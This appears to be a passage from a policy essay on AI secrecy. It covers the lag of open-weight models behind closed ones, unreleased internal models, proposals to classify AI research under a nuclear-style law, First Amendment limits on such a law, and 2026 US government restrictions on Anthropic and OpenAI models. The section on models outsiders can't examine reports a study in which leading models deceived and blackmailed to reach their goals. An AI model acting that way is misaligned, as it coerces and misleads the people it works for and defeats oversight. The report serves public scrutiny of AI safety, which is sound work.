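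Other measures give longer gaps. Since January 2026 the gap has averaged four months on the general index kept by the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions, perhaps because developers tune their models to the tests they can see.

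These figures measure how long rivals take to catch up by any route, so they are evidence of how long the advantage lasts but only weak evidence of whether secrets have leaked. A rival might steal a method, read about it, hire someone who knows it, invent its own, distill another company's model or buy more chips. A secret can leak without shortening the gap if the people who get it lack the chips to use it. And the weights of Claude Fable 5.1 may still be secret, even though anyone can now download a model that scores as well.

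The real gap could be longer than measured because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. It could also be shorter, since Chinese companies may have better private models too.

Aschenbrenner's argument needs a lead much longer than three months. At the rate of progress he assumes, finding methods worth ten times the computing power takes two years of unshared work, and finding methods worth a hundred times takes four. A three-month lead is worth about a third more computing power, though this calculation leaves out the further gains he expected from entirely new kinds of training. He also predicted "far more divergence" between closed and open models once companies stopped publishing. Raschka's figures don't show this. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in 2026. But Aschenbrenner made an exception for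 leaks, so he could argue that the secrets leaked. The figures can't show whether better security would have preserved a longer lead or whether rivals would have caught up anyway.

DeepSeek-R1 is a good test, because it involved the kind of breakthrough that Aschenbrenner hoped to deny China. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first version of o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. By Raschka's count, R1 reached the same level 130 days later. DeepSeek may have had help from o1's answers, but OpenAI could hardly sell the model without revealing that the approach worked. Some insights are easy for outsiders to notice and reverse-engineer, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of a reasoning model as one.

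Rivals can also make the same discovery at almost the same time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that no algorithm could solve a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT much faster than trying every possibility. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates its model's discovery to October 16 and says OpenAI reached its result "independently and concurrently". OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), and the two papers give the same formula for the running time.

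The discoveries were probably separate, but not fully independent. Both models could draw on the same published mathematics, and Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, one of them from 2026. When two models solve a 27-year-old problem on the same day, a common cause is likely. The simplest is that both companies' models had become good enough at about the same time. Anthropic says its model had no human input, but that claim covers only the search for the algorithm, so someone at one company could still have heard that the other was working on the problem.

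Nobody had much reason to hide this result. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, on any input small enough to fit in a real computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility, so it saves no time in practice. Training methods are worth money, but AI models can search for those too. If they do, companies with equally good models may soon discover each other's methods independently. A company whose best model is six months behind might not. This is a further reason to keep a model's weights secret, since a competitor who had them could use the model to make the same discoveries.

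Some people want secrecy to prevent misuse. For that purpose, guarding a model remains useful until anyone can download an equally capable one. The arrival of a better model doesn't change this, because a model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers is still just as dangerous. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that by June 2026 equally capable models were already available to download, and that nobody could any longer reserve AI's hacking abilities for well-meaning users. The measured gaps suggest he was a few months early. A few months are worth little unless software companies use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tools.

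### Models that outsiders can't examine

Companies often have better models than the ones they sell, as Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya describe in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and it did not plan to release that model for months. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reported that the agents ran on a model the public could not yet use.

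Some of this delay is for safety testing, which Delaney and Acharya welcome. But a company whose model speeds up its own research also has a reason not to sell that model to competitors, and the reason gets stronger as the model improves. So the public and policymakers won't be able to see the first models with dangerous skills in hacking or biology. These models are also the most worth stealing, since a thief who waits for the public release loses months.

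The projects that Galison thought secrecy had shielded from criticism, such as the A-12 attack aircraft, wasted money because they didn't work. An unreleased AI model may work well and still have flaws that matter, especially if the company uses it to write code and train its successors. Outsiders find such flaws when they have access to the models. Delaney and Acharya cite a study in which Anthropic tested 16 leading models and found that all of them would deceive, and even blackmail, when it helped them reach their goals. Anthropic could include its competitors' models because their developers had made them available.

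Delaney and Acharya reply that a company can tell people about its models and still protect them from thieves. They want the government to require reports on companies' most capable internal models and how the companies use and secure them. They also want government testers to examine models earlier in development. This is a good answer to the argument about weights. A report that a model can find serious software flaws doesn't help anyone run the model. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof without releasing the model behind it, and mathematicians could examine every step.

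A safety report is harder to check than a proof, because readers can't repeat the tests. To check one, someone outside the company has to use the model, but they don't need a copy. They can query it on the company's servers, and the few tests that require the weights could take place on the company's premises.

Keeping methods secret is harder to reconcile with openness. Reports about what a model can do may show rivals which approach to try, as o1 did. Critics also can't properly judge a safety technique without knowing what it is, and such techniques can fall within RAND's definition of an insight. Researchers published the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, so anyone could study its faults as well as use it. If one company had kept it secret, rivals would have made worse products for a while, and few people outside that company could have pointed out the method's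 faults.

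## Whether government should classify AI research

AI companies now decide which methods to publish. Under a classification law, officials would decide, and a researcher who published a method without permission could go to prison. The best-known claim that American officials were ready to classify AI research comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI.

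### A remark in May 2024

In May 2024 Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, met senior staff in the Biden White House. Andreessen described the meeting to the New York Times the following January, in an interview that Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reproduces in part. He said the officials wanted two or three large AI companies under direct government control, and no start-ups. By his account, when he objected that nobody could ban freely downloadable AI because it is "just math and code on the internet", they replied, "We classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War." They said they would do the same to mathematics or AI if necessary.

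Horowitz remembers a narrower exchange. He told AWG (2026), in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, that he had said to an official that limits on AI models would amount to outlawing some mathematics. The official answered that the government could do that, adding, "We did that in the '40s around nuclear physics." The reply sounds more like a remark about the government's powers than a plan, and even in Andreessen's version the threat is conditional.

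Both accounts come from partners in one firm, who disliked the administration's approach to AI and went on to support Donald Trump. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) pointed out that nobody knew who else was at the meeting or how they remembered it. According to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said of the claim about a few protected companies, "I don't think it's true," and added that officials had never proposed anything like it in their meetings with OpenAI. He didn't address the remark about physics. Somebody probably made the comparison, since two people report it, but that doesn't show that the administration had a policy of classifying AI.

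The comparison is about half right. The Atomic Energy Act's definition of born-secret information, which Mark and Scher (2025) quote in *Governing AI R&D*, covers data on making and using atomic weapons, on producing materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on using those materials to generate energy. The definition doesn't name any branch of physics, but in the 1940s it took in a good deal of basic science, including the properties of uranium itself. Most of physics stayed open, though, and under the 1954 version of the act, officials were to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticism". Horowitz wonders whether classification explains why fundamental physics has advanced so little since Einstein's time, but this is a guess, since he says he doesn't know what is still classified.

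### The case for classifying research

Alex Mark and Aaron Scher work at two AI safety organizations, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher also helped write the plan for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They compare computer chips to the fissile material in a bomb, and better algorithms to nuclear science. A licensing agency could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but it couldn't stop others from building one with a published method. So Mark and Scher would add a second law allowing agencies to classify the research. They want both laws in place before any disaster because they doubt that humans could recover from losing control of a system more capable than humans. They call classification "sound" but don't say the government should prioritize it.

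Mark and Scher's evidence is the nuclear record. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have one. But as Mark and Scher acknowledge, a bomb also takes materials that hardly anyone can get, and AI may not have an equivalent barrier. If so, keeping methods secret would matter more for AI than it did for the bomb, because secrecy would be the only barrier. It would also be much harder, and the nuclear record would be a poor guide, since the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium may explain much of what people credit to secrecy. Mark and Scher take much of their nuclear history from Arvin Quist, the Oak Ridge classification officer whom Galison studied. They repeat his story that American silence about graphite misled the Germans, a story the wartime records don't support well.

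A bigger difficulty is deciding which research to classify. Congress could define nuclear secrets by their purpose, because few people need to know how to enrich uranium unless they want a reactor or a bomb. AI methods can't be separated this way, because a training technique that makes a model better at breaking into computers will usually make it better at ordinary programming too. A law that covered everything useful for frontier AI would make a whole field secret, and a law that listed particular methods would let rivals infer them from the research that remained public. Galison thought that nuclear secrecy had failed in both of these ways. Mark and Scher would let the agencies choose what to classify, but the agencies would face the same difficulty.

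### What the courts would allow

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects AI algorithms but not weights. They rely on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an encryption program that its author could not publish without a license. The courts treated the program's source code as speech because cryptographers use such code to explain ideas to one another. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Training algorithms resemble source code because engineers write, read and argue about them, while weights resemble object code because nobody discusses them number by number. The ruling isn't binding, and a court might give a company's research less protection than a university's.

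The Constitution probably does little to stop the government from restricting weights, but it leaves the least room to restrict methods. This is a problem for anyone who wants to classify AI research, because methods leak more easily than weights.

The government can already classify research that it owns or pays for. But forbidding a private researcher to publish would be a classic prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it occurs. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, even when the information is classified. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as requiring the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

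That standard is hard to meet because the damage must come from the publication itself rather than from other people's later choices, must come soon, and must be impossible to undo through later punishment or payment. Suppose a paper explains how to train a model at a third of the usual cost. Before it led to harm, somebody would have to read it, obtain the chips, train a dangerous model and misuse it. The harm could well be irreparable, but it would be neither direct nor immediate. Mark and Scher concede that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, "even existential ones", and that the government would need hard evidence.

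Classifying AI research would also require a new law. The Supreme Court now expects Congress to clearly authorize any agency action of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher find no existing statute that does so. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his 2023 order on AI, is meant to secure supplies for the military, not to keep information from spreading.

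Even with a law, the ordinary process for writing regulations might be too slow. The White House can take 90 days to review a major proposed rule, the public gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, but the best open-weight model was recently about three months behind the best closed one. By the time officials had classified a method this way, competitors might well be using it. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt the agency from most of these steps, which would also remove most of the chances for outsiders to object.

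### A secret made of public facts

A court has upheld the born-secret rule against a publisher once. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small magazine, called "The H-Bomb Secret: How we got it – why we're telling it". He had no access to classified documents, but pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews with scientists and Department of Energy employees.

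The government sued to stop publication. It conceded that the science was public, but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". This argument makes sense under the Atomic Energy Act, because a person who correctly works out how the parts fit together creates new, secret data about weapon design, even if every part is described in a library.

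Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. In effect, he accepted a loss of lead time as sufficient harm, a much looser reading of "direct" and "immediate" than the words suggest. A judge who read the test the same way might let the government suppress an AI training method. The government dropped the case within months, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information. No higher court has ruled on the born-secret rule.

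Galison also stressed the connections between technical facts, but he concluded that technical secrets can't last, while the government concluded that it had to be able to forbid the connections as well as the facts. The letter in the other newspaper suggests that Galison was closer to the truth.

Because AI models routinely combine scattered facts, Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to them. If a model explained how to build a nuclear weapon, its answer could be Restricted Data even if all its training data were public. A company that runs the model on its own servers can filter such answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. But nobody can reliably filter a model that people run on their own computers, so Zhang and Henderson think the weights of an open-weight model might themselves be born secret if users could extract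 the information from it.

The act punishes people who communicate such data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States. Zhang and Henderson note that Judge Warren more or less assumed that this condition was met once he had decided that the article was dangerous. They add that AI companies have publicly warned that their models may soon help people make nuclear and other weapons, and prosecutors could quote those warnings. This could create a bad incentive, because a company that said nothing about the danger might be safer in court than one that tested for it and published the results.

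This would apply an old law about nuclear weapons to a new way of finding things out. It would not classify AI research, and papers on how to train models could be published as freely as before. Zhang and Henderson want the government to tell developers in advance at what point a model raises the problem. But they doubt that restricting information is the right approach if anyone with a good model can reconstruct the secrets. They recall John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear bomb on paper in 1976 from public sources. The government classified his paper. Phillips had wanted to show that the government should guard its plutonium better, which would help even if bomb designs were no longer secret.

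### What the government did in 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI in early June 2026. According to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, it was meant to oversee the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. The order set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government could share and fix software vulnerabilities. It also called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that this disclaimer was necessary because the order cited no statute that would have allowed such a requirement.

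On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter requiring it to deny all foreign nationals, in any country, access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then withdrew both models for everyone. Bloomberg published the letter four days after it was sent. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the department cited a rule against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China. The department didn't say how the models would help them, or why the ban had to cover people from everywhere else.

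The directive's legal basis was also doubtful. Under American export law, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, but a person who uses Fable sees only its answers, not its weights or code. The government could reply that foreign companies can distill the model from its answers, but the export rules don't count the release of object code to a foreigner in the country as an export, even though a patient engineer can work backward from it to the source code. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the directive on these grounds.

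The government reversed the directive before any court ruled. The models came back on July 1, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes talks that involved the National Security Agency, the Treasury and several White House offices, amid "personality clashes and poor communication".

OpenAI met similar pressure. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company confirmed on June 26 that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. Stratfor warned that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration, but he didn't say what they were (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, 2026).

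In August the White House invited staff from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to review the finished framework, Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in The Information. By October, Conner writes, the administration had still not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued for records. Agencies sued for records usually have to give a legal ground for each document they withhold, so the suit could establish whether the framework is classified or just unpublished.

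### Rules, access and research

People who worry about "classifying AI" often run together several policies that restrict different things.

| Policy | What it restricts | Evidence | Galison's worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret rules | What the public knows of the government's demands | The unpublished framework; OpenAI's undisclosed changes | Citizens can't check the government's case |
| Restricted access | Who may use a model | The June 12 directive; the first release of GPT-5.6 | Outsiders can't find the flaws |
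| Classified research | What researchers may publish | One reported remark from 2024; none of the 2026 measures does this | The secret gets out anyway, at great cost |

Galison wrote long before any of these events, so the last column is an application of his essay and not his own verdict.

The government has legitimate reasons to keep parts of a testing framework secret. A developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them, and a list of the abilities that most worry the National Security Agency would interest other intelligence services. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. These reasons apply to test questions and results, but they don't explain why the public can't know which models the framework covers, who makes the decisions, or how a company can challenge one. Tech Policy Press considers the possibility that a classified assessment of a model's capabilities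 will trigger the review, in which case a developer might not know in advance whether the rules applied to it.

The answer matters more if the framework isn't really voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only", and a company that had watched Anthropic lose two products in June would have good reason to join. Mark and Scher, who favor licensing, list what courts require of a licensing system that affects speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, review by a judge, and a government that bears the burden of justifying a refusal. Nobody outside can tell whether the framework has any of these. Galison's argument that technical secrets leak doesn't apply to secret rules, which are subjective secrets. Officials made them up and can change them, so no laboratory will rediscover them.

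Restricting access to the models doesn't hide any knowledge that the companies had planned to publish. Anthropic was never going to give its users the weights. For 19 days, the June directive kept everyone from using the models and noticing what was wrong with them. Vetted early access, like the kind OpenAI agreed to, is less harmful if the vetted organizations include independent testers and the delay is short. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* contrasts these measures with Andreessen and Horowitz's 2024 complaints about the Biden administration. That is a fair point about politics, but it doesn't show whether the measures were wise.

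Classifying research would be a much larger step, and Galison's main argument applies to it in full. AI methods are objective secrets, and two companies can reach the same result on the same day, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act could forbid both companies to publish what they had found for themselves. They might not even be able to look up whether a method was secret, because anyone who read a detailed list of classified methods would learn what works, and the government would therefore have to classify the list.
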